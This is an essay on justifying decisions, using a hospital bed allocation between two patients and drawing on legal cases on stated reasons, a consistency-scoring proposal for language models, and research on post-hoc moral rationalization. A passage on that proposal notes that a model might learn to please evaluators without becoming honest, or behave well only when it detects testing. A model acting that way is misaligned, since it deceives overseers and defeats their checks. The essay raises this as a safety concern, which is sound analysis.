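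Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human deciders are. Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) give this some support, as the results suggest that people demand less transparency from human deciders than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), the researchers attribute this to people wrongly believing they understand how other humans decide.

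Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* opposes the argument, which it reduces to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human deciders, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. The second premise looks weak even if the first is true. A flaw in a widely used system affects patients in every hospital that has bought it, while one doctor's bad habit affects only her own patients, which is a reason to demand more transparency from the system. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends a higher standard for algorithms in some situations. The comparison with people still matters when a hospital has to choose between a system and a doctor. Rejecting the system for its opacity would be a mistake if the doctor was just as opaque and less accurate.

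### What a track record can show

A hospital has to decide which results to count before it can judge its system by them. Suppose it handles a hundred pairs of patients like Ana and Ben. Of the hundred patients given beds, 80 should survive if the hospital always chooses the patient like Ana, but only 60 if it always chooses the patient like Ben. Yet always choosing the patient like Ben saves about ten more people when the patients without beds are also counted, so a hospital that tracked only the patients it admitted would favor the worse policy.

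It would also need a lot of cases. If two hospitals each handle a hundred such pairs, one under each policy, the better policy should produce ten extra survivors on average. With independent outcomes, the variance of the difference in survivors is 0.32 + 0.49 = 0.81 per pair, or 81 over a hundred pairs, so the standard deviation is nine. The worse policy therefore has about a one in eight chance of coming out ahead. Real patients vary far more than these, and some decisions are so rare that no hospital will ever make a hundred of them.

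London's examples suggest in reply that reasons are not a reliable substitute for data. Drug companies have a rationale for every drug they test, yet about half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail. Inspecting a system can still be useful when data are scarce. Rich Caruana and colleagues described an accurate model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. In the hospital records they *were* less likely to die, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would have put them in danger. Comparing its predictions with past deaths would not have exposed the problem. A trial might have, but it would have put patients at risk. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight given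 to asthma. They inspected the model itself, though, and reasons written by the system might not have mentioned asthma.

A decider can also do well on average but badly for one group. Robbins mentions a program that was better than dermatologists at recognising cancerous moles but did badly on dark skin. He points out that this is a fault in its performance and not in its reasons, since the program never counted skin colour against anyone. The remedy is to keep a separate record for each group, which requires enough patients in each.

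Another difficulty is that a decider can do the right thing by luck. Arpaly discusses Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. She thinks that even in a world where the profit motive always led to right action, there would be something accidental about his doing the right thing, and he would deserve no moral credit for it. Someone who judges by conduct can accept this and reply that a hospital isn't trying to decide whether its system deserves credit, and that patients in that world would be safe with a system like the grocer.

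They might not be safe in ours, where honesty sometimes stops paying. Another of Arpaly's characters, Ron, would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish, and he believes killing is wrong only when the victim is Jewish. He has done Tamara no harm, but he could be a danger to her neighbours who aren't Jewish. The best version of the view therefore counts what a decider would do in other cases as well as what it has done. A hospital can test a system on altered cases to see what it would do, but it won't learn how the imaginary patients would have fared, so someone still has to judge whether the system chose well.

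None of this gives Ben's family much basis for challenging the decision. Even if the hospital's system is usually right, they can't tell whether it was right about Ben. A defender of the view could propose letting them check his file and have the system rerun, which would correct a mistake caused by an outdated figure without anyone having to explain the decision. Robbins himself treats the ability to contest a decision as a separate goal from keeping it under human control, and allows that it sometimes requires giving the person affected an explanation. Ben's family would need an explanation if they objected to counting years of life, because rerunning the system with correct figures would only apply the same rule again.

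The case for judging by results is therefore strongest when decisions are frequent, their results appear quickly, and everyone agrees on what counts as a good result, as in detecting cardiac arrest over the telephone. The demand for reasons is more compelling when the decision is rare or its aim is disputed, especially when someone with a serious claim loses. In a review of the medical debate, Blackman is persuaded by the case against black boxes that act on their own, but not by the case against all medical systems that lack explanations.

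Allocating a bed involves both kinds of question. The hospital can check its survival estimates against what happens to large numbers of patients, and if they are accurate, it hardly matters whether the system can explain them. But whether to prefer Ana for her additional years depends on what the hospital should aim for, which it can't settle by checking results.

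## The view that a decider should be held to the reasons it gives

People who disagree about whether the hospital should count Ana's additional years may never persuade one another, but they can still check whether it applies the reason it gave Ben's family to the next two patients. If it said that Ana got the bed because she was more likely to survive, it should favour the patient more likely to survive next time too, or explain what is different.

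### Why a reason reaches beyond one case

In "Giving Reasons" (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer observed that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. The decision "Ana should have this bed" is about one patient, but the reason "because she is more likely to survive" applies whenever two patients compete for a bed and one has the better chance. Schauer held that giving such a reason commits the decider, at least provisionally, to deciding future cases in the same way, whereas a parent who says "because I said so" makes no such commitment.

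Schauer thought that holding deciders to their reasons could also justify their giving none. A court that has studied only one dispute may not foresee what its reason would imply for later ones. Some deciders already give no reasons. Juries don't explain their verdicts, and the US Supreme Court usually doesn't say why it declines to hear an appeal.

The commitment is provisional because other considerations can outweigh a reason or cancel it. Suppose the hospital must next choose between two patients, and the one more likely to survive has refused intensive care. The hospital can give the bed to the other patient without contradicting what it told Ben's family. But it has now given a second general reason, so it will have to respect other patients' refusals too.

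Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher who defends moral particularism, denies that a consideration must count the same way in every case. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but in his example it stops being one if they stole the book from a library. Schauer's argument can survive this objection, because a borrower who keeps the book can explain why the usual reason doesn't apply, and must then say the same about other stolen books or point to a further difference. A decider who treats two cases differently and can't name any difference between them can't defend the decisions this way.

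People can test for this kind of consistency without agreeing on who should get the bed. The table shows whether Ana or Ben would get it under each of three possible reasons when something in Ana's file changes. As before, Ana would live 45 more years if she survived, and Ben 15.

| Change to Ana's file | More likely to survive with the bed | More expected years from the bed | Larger gain in the chance of survival |
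|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ana | Ana | Ben |
| Survival with the bed falls to 55% | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Survival falls to 55% with the bed and 25% without it | Ben | Ana | Ben |
| Survival would give her only 15 more years | Ana | Ben | Ben |

Doctors who disagree about which reason is best can agree on every entry in the table. If the system's stated reason for choosing Ana is her better chance of survival, it should choose Ben in the second and third rows and Ana in the fourth. Of the three changes, only those in the third and fourth rows can expose a system whose choices actually depend on expected years, because in those rows expected years and the stated reason favour different patients.

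### The grounds an agency gave

American courts have long held government agencies to their stated reasons. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), managers of a utility company had bought its shares during a reorganisation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, refused to let them exchange those shares for shares in the new company on the same terms as other investors. It said it was applying principles judges had already laid down about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that the earlier cases established no such rule. In court the Commission also pointed to the special dangers of letting managers trade during a reorganisation, but the Court judged the order only on the grounds the Commission had originally given.

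The Commission reconsidered the case and reached the same result, now relying on its own experience with reorganisations, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947. Holding a decider to its reasons therefore doesn't guarantee the losing side a better outcome. But the Commission had to adopt a reason it was prepared to defend, and other companies could see what that reason would imply for them.

This is stricter than the way appeal courts usually treat lower courts, whose correct results they can uphold even if the reasons given were wrong. The Court explained in *Chenery* that an agency's order is different when it depends on a judgment that Congress entrusted to the agency, because judges who supplied a better argument would be making that judgment themselves. Similarly, if the hospital's ethics committee is supposed to decide whether years of life count, a lawyer can't settle the question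 afterwards by finding an argument that would have supported choosing Ana.

An agency can also give a reason that would justify its decision but had little to do with it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Records showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had asked other parts of the government to request it before the Justice Department agreed to. The Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data with the Census Bureau, which is hard to explain if it needed the data.

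The Supreme Court thought the evidence before Ross would have allowed him to add the question, and it accepted that officials often have unstated reasons besides the ones they give. It still refused to uphold the decision because the stated reason seemed contrived, and the government eventually dropped the question. Babic and colleagues would have a reviewing court judge the quality of the argument, except where there is evidence of bribery. Nobody had bribed Ross, so the exception would have to be wider to cover his case. Without a wider exception, officials could give whichever reason a court was most likely to accept, and citizens would learn nothing from it about what those officials would do next.

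### Comparing the jurors struck with those kept

Lawyers in American criminal trials can remove a limited number of prospective jurors through peremptory strikes, which they normally don't have to explain. *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) prohibited prosecutors from using these strikes on the basis of race, and the Supreme Court developed a three-step procedure to enforce the rule. First, the defendant must present enough evidence to suggest discrimination. The prosecutor must then give a race-neutral reason for each disputed strike. Finally, the defence can argue that the reason is a pretext, and the judge decides whether it is.

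*Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005) shows how a comparison can expose a pretext. At Thomas Miller-El's murder trial in Dallas, prosecutors struck Billy Jean Fields, a black man who supported the death penalty, from the jury pool. They said Fields would not vote for a death sentence if the defendant could be rehabilitated. Fields had said he thought anyone could be rehabilitated, but that this wouldn't stop him from voting for death. The prosecutors had accepted several people who were not black and had expressed stronger reservations. One of them, Sandra Hearn, said she believed in the death penalty if a criminal could not be rehabilitated and kept committing the same type of crime.

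If doubts about executing people who might reform were the reason for striking Fields, they were a better reason for striking Hearn. The Court could conclude this without deciding whether such doubts make someone a bad juror. Lipton's account of contrastive explanation also implies that a belief Fields shared with Hearn can't explain why the prosecutors struck him and kept her, even if it played some part in their thinking about him.

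When the defence pointed out that they had misdescribed Fields's answers, the prosecutors gave a new reason, his brother's criminal conviction. They had shown little interest in the brother while questioning Fields, and the Court didn't believe them. It insisted that a prosecutor must be judged on the reasons he gives, even if a judge can later think of a better one. This is close to the rule in *Chenery* but has a different purpose. The Court in *Miller-El* wanted to know the prosecutors' motive, and a reason they offered only after another had failed was poor evidence of it.

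The dissenting justices objected that the jurors being compared also differed in other ways. Jurors always do, and the majority replied that a test requiring identical jurors would be useless. But the objection has some force, because a prosecutor might accept a juror who gave one worrying answer but otherwise strongly favoured the prosecution. Comparing jurors on that answer alone would then make a sincere strike against another juror look dishonest. Judges therefore have to consider whether the other differences could plausibly have mattered, and whether the prosecutor mentioned them at the time.

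A prosecutor can also create differences by looking harder at some people than at others. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the state had tried Curtis Flowers six times for the same four murders. At the sixth trial, it put a total of 145 questions to the five black prospective jurors it struck, and a total of 12 to the eleven white jurors who served. The more questions a lawyer asks someone, the more likely he is to find an answer he can cite against them. A fair comparison requires similar information about everyone. If the hospital's system ordered extra tests only for older patients, it would find more reasons to turn them away, and it might still apply each reason consistently to the information in its files.

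The comparison never took place in the case that led to the US Supreme Court's *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026). Terry Pitchford, a black teenager, faced a capital murder charge in Mississippi, and the prosecutor struck four of the five black potential jurors. He said that one had returned to court 15 minutes late, that two had brothers convicted of violent offences, and that the fourth was young, unmarried and a father, like Pitchford. The trial judge declared each reason race-neutral and moved on. A jury of eleven white people and one black person convicted Pitchford and sentenced him to death. After the trial, his lawyers argued in a motion that the prosecutor had not struck white people with similar family and marital circumstances.

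The US Supreme Court held in May 2026, by five votes to four, that the trial judge had wrongly left out the third step and that the Mississippi Supreme Court had unreasonably found that Pitchford had waived it. The justices didn't decide whether the prosecutor's reasons were pretexts. None of those reasons mentions race, and a judge can't tell from reading them whether the prosecutor applied them to everyone. Someone has to check whether he kept a white juror who was late or whose brother had a similar conviction. The defence never had a proper chance to make that argument during jury selection.

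### Reasons for automated decisions

A person refused credit by a computer faces a harder task than Pitchford's lawyers, because she usually can't see what happened to other applicants. European law gives her some help. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment in case C-203/22, describes an Austrian customer who wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient.

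The court held that the customer was entitled to a description of the "procedure and principles actually applied", clear enough to show which personal data had gone into the decision and how. Providing the algorithm would not be enough, since few people could understand it. It might be appropriate instead to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If a company tells an applicant that she would have passed with two fewer missed payments, she knows how it should treat an otherwise similar applicant who has two fewer. She can also challenge the company if its records count a payment she made on time as missed.

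A good argument for refusing people with poor credit would not satisfy this requirement if Dun & Bradstreet's system had used some other principle. If a company objects that an accurate description would reveal trade secrets, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires it to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which will decide how much the customer can see.

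Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a similar right when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The text, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". An accompanying recital refers to decisions based mainly on a system's output, so the right can apply even when a person formally made the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

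It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). In June, the Council of the European Union (2026) adopted an amending regulation that postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems but not Article 86, so the right appears to apply already. However, the postponed rules include those for classifying systems as high-risk. For the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, such as those that assess creditworthiness, the classification rules apply only from 2 December 2027. A company could argue that until then nobody can say which of its systems the right covers.

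In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or to reach a qualifying score. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised lenders that these duties still applied when their algorithms were too complex for them to explain. Congress put the duty to give reasons in the Act itself, so the Bureau can't abolish it by withdrawing that advice.

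Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered, but the lender needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. An applicant given this reason can guess that a longer residence would help, but not how long she needs to stay at one address. She couldn't show that the lender had broken its own rule unless it treated two people with the same length of residence differently, and even then the lender could point to another difference in their files.

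### A score for related cases

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a mathematical form of this kind of checking for language models. Developers usually train and test a model by scoring each answer separately, but Pres and colleagues want to score groups of related cases together, because some faults appear only when answers are compared. For example, a model might tell one user that an essay is good and another that the same essay is bad, depending on what each seems to want to hear. Each answer may look reasonable on its own.

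They call the scoring rule a consistency function, written φ. It takes a set of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and the model's outputs y₁, …, yₙ, and returns a single number. A simple version is

φ = 1[R(x₁, …, xₙ) → S(y₁, …, yₙ)] − 1.

R is a relation that may hold between the inputs, and S is the relation that should then hold between the outputs. The bracket equals 1 if the conditional is true and 0 if it is false, so φ is 0 for a consistent group and −1 for an inconsistent one. For example, R might be "these two files differ only in the patients' names" and S might be "the bed goes to the patient with the same figures in both". Pres and colleagues call a requirement an invariance if the output should stay the same when the input changes, and an equivariance if the output should change in a particular way. An equivariance might require the bed to go to the other patient if someone swapped all of Ana's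 figures with all of Ben's.

A language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so Pres and colleagues use the average value of φ. Suppose the hospital's system chooses Ana in 90% of runs with her original file, and chooses Ben in 70% of runs when her chance of survival with the bed is lowered to 55%. Both choices are needed to match the system's stated reason. If the runs are independent, the system makes both choices in 63% of pairs (0.9 × 0.7), so its average score is −0.37. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the patient more likely to survive ought to get the bed.

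The version closest to Schauer's argument involves checking a model's description of itself against its behaviour. Pres and colleagues call this consistency at the meta-level, because one output is about the others. The description might be a general claim, such as "I am honest", a prediction that the model would refuse one request but not another, or a reasoning trace. If a fact is decisive according to the trace, a tester can change that fact and see whether the answer changes as the trace implies.

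Developers can remove a mismatch by training the model to describe its behaviour more accurately or to behave as it described. Both improve the score, but the results may be very different. If the hospital's system gives survival as its reason but actually counts years, the first approach would make it report that it counts years, while the second would make it stop counting them. Huckleberry Finn would have had to turn Jim in to make his conduct match his principles.

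One objection that Pres and colleagues discuss is that their proposal only shifts the difficulty to choosing the relations R and S. They reply that recognising an inconsistency is easier than writing a consistent set of answers, and that language models can do much of the checking. This seems right for paraphrases of a factual question, but it is less convincing for moral cases, where people often disagree about which cases are alike. Starting from a stated reason reduces this problem because the decider has said which feature matters, although a tester still has to interpret its words.

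They also recognise that a model could avoid contradiction by becoming uselessly cautious. A system that always answered "both patients have important claims" would be consistent but wouldn't decide who gets the bed. They therefore recommend combining the consistency score with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers. They don't want models to be perfectly consistent. Too much consistency might make a model rigid where it ought to respond to context, though they leave open when this would happen.

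Some other objections concern safety. People may reward a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, so a model trained on their judgments of consistency could learn to satisfy them without becoming honest. Training a model to behave consistently across many situations might also encourage it to form a stable picture of itself, including the fact that people are testing it. A model with bad aims could use that knowledge to behave well under scrutiny. Pres and colleagues acknowledge these dangers, but think that models able to describe their own behaviour reliably would be easier to oversee, and suggest that such a model might report an intention to deceive. The last suggestion seems optimistic, because a model can learn to describe itself accurately in the kinds of case its developers check, and they would have little evidence about the rest.

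### Vague reasons, bad principles and changes of mind

The easiest way to stay consistent with a reason is to make it vague. If the hospital had told Ben's family that Ana was "the more suitable candidate", nothing it did afterwards could have contradicted that. Holding deciders to their reasons gives them an incentive to give vague ones, or none when they have the choice. This is why the American duty to give *specific* reasons matters, even if "length of residence" is less specific than an applicant might want.

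A reason can also be too narrow. "Because she is 35, has an 80% chance of survival and arrived at 4.10 on Tuesday" excludes almost everyone but Ana, so the next patient learns nothing from it. A useful reason has to cover other cases and rule out some choices in them. The hospital could be required to say, before it knows which altered cases the testers will use, how low Ana's chance of survival would have to fall for it to choose Ben. It could also list exceptions in advance. An exception introduced only after the system has made an awkward choice deserves the same suspicion as the prosecutors' mention of Fields's brother.

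A decider can follow specific reasons as firmly as Himmler followed his principles, and the reasons can still be bad. In jury selection, for example, a prosecutor who struck everyone with a convicted brother would pass a test of whether he applied that reason equally to black and white jurors. But if convictions were more common in the county's black families, he would also remove a larger share of its black jurors, and someone would have to ask whether a brother's conviction was a good enough reason to exclude anyone.

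So the principle needs separate scrutiny, for example by Scanlon's test of whether the people it burdens could reasonably reject it. Consistency helps with this, because critics can't examine a principle properly if the decider abandons it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Consistency also makes some bad principles a burden to the people who hold them. An official who excuses a friend's late tax return because of a family illness will have to excuse strangers for the same reason. But a fanatic may accept that burden, and a computer system doesn't feel it, so making a model more consistent doesn't guarantee better judgments.

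A decider may also depart from its earlier reason because it has learned something. Suppose the hospital's staff read Ben's case again and conclude that they were wrong to ignore how each patient would do without the bed. The next week they choose a patient who has a lower chance of survival but would benefit more from the bed. They are right to break the commitment they made when they explained the choice of Ana.

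John Rawls described this kind of revision in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People begin with principles and with carefully considered judgments about particular cases. When the two conflict, they can revise either, until the principles and judgments support one another, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. An inconsistency is then a reason to reconsider, but it does not determine which of the two to change. Critics reply that people who start from prejudiced judgments may end up with a coherent set of prejudices, which is another reason to let outsiders examine the result.

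It is hard to distinguish a change of mind from an excuse, but American administrative law has a sensible rule for this. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), a broadcasting regulator had begun to penalise isolated swear words that it used to tolerate. The Supreme Court held that an agency may change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons for the new policy. The Court also held that the agency need not prove the new policy better than the old, but must explain more if people have relied on the old policy or if the agency now contradicts its earlier findings of fact.

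Under a similar rule, the hospital would announce that it had dropped survival with the bed as its criterion, explain why, and apply the new criterion to everyone from then on. It should also tell Ben's family, even though it is too late to give him the bed. Anyone who suspected that the change was an excuse could check how often the hospital revised its reasons and whether the revisions kept helping the same kind of patient.

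A language model that cites Ana's chance of survival in one run and her additional years in another run on the same file has not revised its reason in this sense, because it received no new information between the runs. Even a real revision may not carry over to next week unless somebody records it and gives it to the system. The hospital has to choose which reason it will defend and then check that the system applies it.

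## The view that reasons are composed after the decision

A hospital could apply its stated reason to every later patient even if that reason had nothing to do with choosing Ana. Someone may have thought of it only when Ben's family asked. Some psychologists believe that people come up with most of their moral reasons after they have decided, usually without noticing.

### Haidt's model

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, proposed that quick intuitions cause most moral judgments, and that reasoning follows when somebody asks for a justification. He uses "intuition" to mean a verdict that appears in a person's mind, with a feeling of approval or disapproval, without awareness of the steps that led to it. When challenged, the person builds a case for the verdict like a lawyer, although she may feel like a judge looking for the truth.

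Haidt called this the social intuitionist model because it gives other people a large part in moral judgment. Suppose a nurse hears that Ana got the bed and immediately feels that this was unfair to Ben. She looks for arguments that support the feeling and gives them to a colleague. Haidt thinks that if she persuades him, it will be because her words gave him a new intuition. The colleague may also come to agree simply because they are friends. Haidt accepts that people sometimes reason their way to a verdict alone, or change their minds by imagining themselves in someone else's place, but he thinks both are less common.

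Some of Haidt's evidence comes from reinterpreting older research. People who believe that life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion, and earlier researchers thought the belief caused the opposition. Haidt pointed out that the correlation would look the same if people opposed abortion first and adopted the belief to support their view. Young children often say an act is wrong because the person who did it will get punished, but the psychologist Elliot Turiel found that children of that age also call hitting wrong when nobody punishes it. Haidt concluded that the children were giving a reason that sounded right, perhaps one they had heard from adults.

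He presented the model only as a plausible alternative because much of his evidence came from outside morality, including experiments in which people misreport why they acted. The model describes how people judge and doesn't recommend judging that way. He also thought reasoning might work objectively when people have enough time, want to be accurate, have no earlier verdict to defend and aren't trying to please anyone.

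### Julie and Mark

Haidt's paper opens with a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once while travelling together. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, feel closer afterwards, keep it secret and decide not to do it again. Most people who hear the story immediately say it was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They suggest the pair will suffer emotionally, although the story says otherwise. Many end up saying they can't explain why, but just know it's wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

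The main evidence for this view is *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a small study based on interviews with about thirty students at the University of Virginia. The lecture slides *What is moral dumbfounding?* list its five tasks. In one, the students judged whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, a dilemma with obvious reasons on both sides. Two others used stories about shocking but supposedly harmless acts, one about Julie and Mark and one about a woman who eats a piece of a corpse. The last two tasks were unpleasant but not immoral. Students were invited to drink juice after a sterilised cockroach had been dipped in it, and to sign a paper that sold their souls but stated that it wasn't binding. The interviewer argued against whatever reasons the students gave, and they then filled in a questionnaire.

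The students defended their views about Heinz better than their views about incest or cannibalism, where they more often admitted having no reasons or simply declared the act wrong. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20% of them approved of what Julie and Mark did at the start of the interview and 32% at the end, so the interviewer persuaded about four of the thirty students. Some of the other 68% may have had a reason that the interviewer had failed to answer, so they were not necessarily all dumbfounded.

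Royzman and colleagues suspected that most of them did. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the pair would keep their secret (83 on average). They did not believe that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nobody would suffer bad consequences (20). If they doubted that the act was harmless, they had an ordinary reason to condemn it, and an interviewer who told them that no harm had occurred was asking them to set that reason aside.

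In a second study, the researchers repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of the act. Nineteen of the 21 heard the counterargument, and none changed their verdict. Seventeen dropped at least one of their reasons, and 15 of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but felt the act was wrong. By the original study's standards, they looked dumbfounded. Yet all 21 then said they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, most students who could explain it said they had felt pressured to drop their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

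In their third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students several times over a semester to find any who had no reason to object. Students qualified if they accepted both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen qualified, and four of those had said that the act was wrong. In interviews, one of the four withdrew her verdict, another gave up the principle about harm, and a third said he had only been reporting what society thinks. That left one student out of 53 who was dumbfounded in the original sense.

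The figure of one in 53 may understate how common dumbfounding is, because 39 of the students could not have counted as dumbfounded whatever they said in an interview. Some of them counted as having a reason just because they chose the statement that breaking a norm is wrong even when it harms nobody. In his doctoral thesis, *"It's wrong but I can't explain why!"* (2018), Cillian McHugh tested whether people who endorse such reasons rely on them. He found that people did not reliably state the reasons that were supposed to guide their judgments, or apply the principles consistently in other contexts. A paper he published with colleagues in 2020 therefore used a stricter standard. To count as having a harm-based reason, participants had to mention harm without prompting, endorse it when asked, and apply it to other risky activities such as boxing. Few met all three conditions, and dumbfounding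 reappeared.

That standard may be too strict. Someone can object to a risk of emotional damage between siblings and still accept the risks of boxing, because she thinks that families deserve special protection or that sport has benefits. McHugh also looked for the cause of dumbfounding. If it occurs because intuition works faster than reasoning, distracting people while they think should produce more of it. Seven studies tried to make reasons harder or easier to find, but they produced weak evidence for both this explanation and a rival one. McHugh could produce dumbfounding in the laboratory, but his results do little to confirm Haidt's account of why it happens.

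Royzman and colleagues make a good case that people who seem to have run out of reasons often haven't. It is harder to establish whether those reasons produced the verdict. In the third study, when the analysis included both disgust and doubts about the siblings' relationship, only the doubts predicted disapproval. But the students gave their verdicts four weeks before they answered the questions about harm, and Royzman and colleagues accept that people may infer harm from a prior sense that an act is wrong. A belief formed this way is sincere and may be true, but it didn't lead the person to condemn the act.

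### Writing the conclusion first

In "The Bottom Line" (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, explains why it matters whether the conclusion or the reasons come first. He imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. There are signs of which box it is, but none is conclusive. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet of paper and then fills the space above with every sign that favours B. A second person lists all the signs, weighs them, and only then writes a conclusion at the bottom.

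Once the arguer has written his conclusion in ink on the last line, no argument he adds above it can make it more likely to be true. That likelihood depends only on what made him write the conclusion, which was the owner's money. Yudkowsky's everyday example is a driver whose brakes squeal and who doesn't want to pay for repairs. The driver may find several good arguments that the car is fine, but his safety depends on how he chose that conclusion, and his real rule was to avoid expensive repairs.

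Suppose the hospital's press officer can find a presentable reason for 95% of the system's correct choices and 90% of its incorrect ones. Someone initially thinks the choice of Ana is equally likely to be right or wrong, then learns that the press officer has found a reason for it. Her probability that the choice was right should rise only from 50% to about 51%, since 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) is about 0.51.

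But a reason also contains facts that a reader can check. The figures for Ana's and Ben's survival are still evidence when an advocate gives them, as long as the reader remembers that the advocate selected them. The stated reason leaves out each patient's chance of survival without the bed, which someone arguing for Ana would prefer not to mention. Yudkowsky meant his essay as a warning about one's own thinking, and he cautioned against using it to dismiss unwelcome conclusions by calling their defenders clever arguers.

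His "Is That Your True Rejection?" (2008) suggests testing a stated reason by asking whether the person would change their mind if it no longer applied. People who rejected his ideas about advanced AI sometimes explained that he had no PhD, but he doubted that they would have accepted the ideas if he had earned one. If removing an objection wouldn't change the person's mind, answering it wastes both sides' effort. Turiel's findings about children fit the same pattern, because taking away the punishment didn't change their verdict.

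This test can mislead when there is more than one reason. Suppose the hospital's system gives the bed to the patient more likely to survive with it, and chooses the younger patient if there is a tie. Ana's better chance of survival decided the original case. If a tester lowers her chance to 60%, the same as Ben's, the system will still choose her, now because she is younger. The tester would be wrong to conclude that survival had played no part. Lowering her chance to 55% would avoid the mistake, since the system would then choose Ben.

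Another problem with asking people "Would you change your mind?" is that their answer is one more statement about their own thinking, and it may be as wrong as the first reason they gave. A hospital can instead run its system again to see whether the decision changes.

### What such reasons are good for

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber accept that people mostly look for arguments on their own side, but they deny that this makes reasoning a failure. In "Why Do Humans Reason?" (2011), they argued that reasoning evolved for producing arguments to persuade others and for evaluating other people's arguments. *A Vote for Reason* (2014) summarises their view as being that people who defend their views are really seeking support for what they already believe. This summary covers only half of their theory, because they also think people judge others' arguments much more carefully than their own.

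A 2016 study by Mercier, Emmanuel Trouche and others tested this. Participants gave arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then evaluated arguments that supposedly came from other people, one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected it, and they were more likely to do so when the answer it supported was invalid.

If Mercier and Sperber are right, one-sided arguments can be useful provided someone argues for the other side and both are willing to listen. Each person can then concentrate on making one case and leave the criticism to others. They cite experiments with a logic puzzle that about one person in ten solves alone but most groups solve after discussion. People recognise the puzzle's answer once someone explains it, but the hospital's choice between Ana and Ben may have no such answer. Mercier and Sperber also expect discussion to make matters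 worse among people who already agree, because they give one another more arguments and nobody objects. A committee of doctors who all favour younger patients, for example, could become more certain of that view by discussing it.

Fiery Cushman's "Rationalization is Rational" (2020) argues that inventing reasons can be useful even when nobody else hears them. He defines rationalization as acting first, then working out which beliefs and desires would have made the act rational, and often adopting them. The result is a fiction as an account of the act, since the act may have come from habit, instinct or a social norm. But habits and instincts can contain useful information that a person has never put into words, and inventing a reason is one way to extract it.

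For example, a doctor might feel uneasy about sending a patient home and keep him in hospital. When a colleague asks why, she looks at the patient again and says that he was breathing too fast. She hadn't consciously noticed his breathing, so her explanation doesn't accurately describe how she decided. But if fast breathing really is a sign of danger, she now has a rule she can teach to students and apply deliberately, and her rationalization can become the actual reason for a later decision.

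The value of a reason invented after a decision depends on what led to the decision. If the doctor's unease came from years of seeing patients deteriorate, the reason she invents will probably reflect something real about her patients. But if she keeps middle-class patients in because she finds them easier to talk to, and then tells herself that they follow treatment better, her rule is based on prejudice. She could invent a reason in the same way in both cases, so somebody has to check the rule against what happens to patients.

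### Examining the process or judging the argument

People who believe that reasons are composed after the decision disagree about how to respond. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, thinks that designers of AI systems should reject plausible rationalizations and require genuine insight into why a system acted. He wants the system to record, as it decides, the options it considers and why it favours one of them. When someone asks a question later, it should find the relevant record, pick out the parts that matter, and express them in terms the person understands.

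Langley's example of a good justification is a driver who runs red lights because his passenger has a ruptured appendix, and who can explain afterwards that saving a life took priority over traffic laws. Langley is more optimistic than Haidt about such explanations. He grants that they are seldom perfect but thinks they often reveal something about how the person made the decision. He is much stricter with machines, and says that opaque policies learned from large sets of training data are not acceptable. That would exclude language models, whose written reasoning, like human reasons, may be composed after the decision. It might also exclude the most accurate system available to a hospital.

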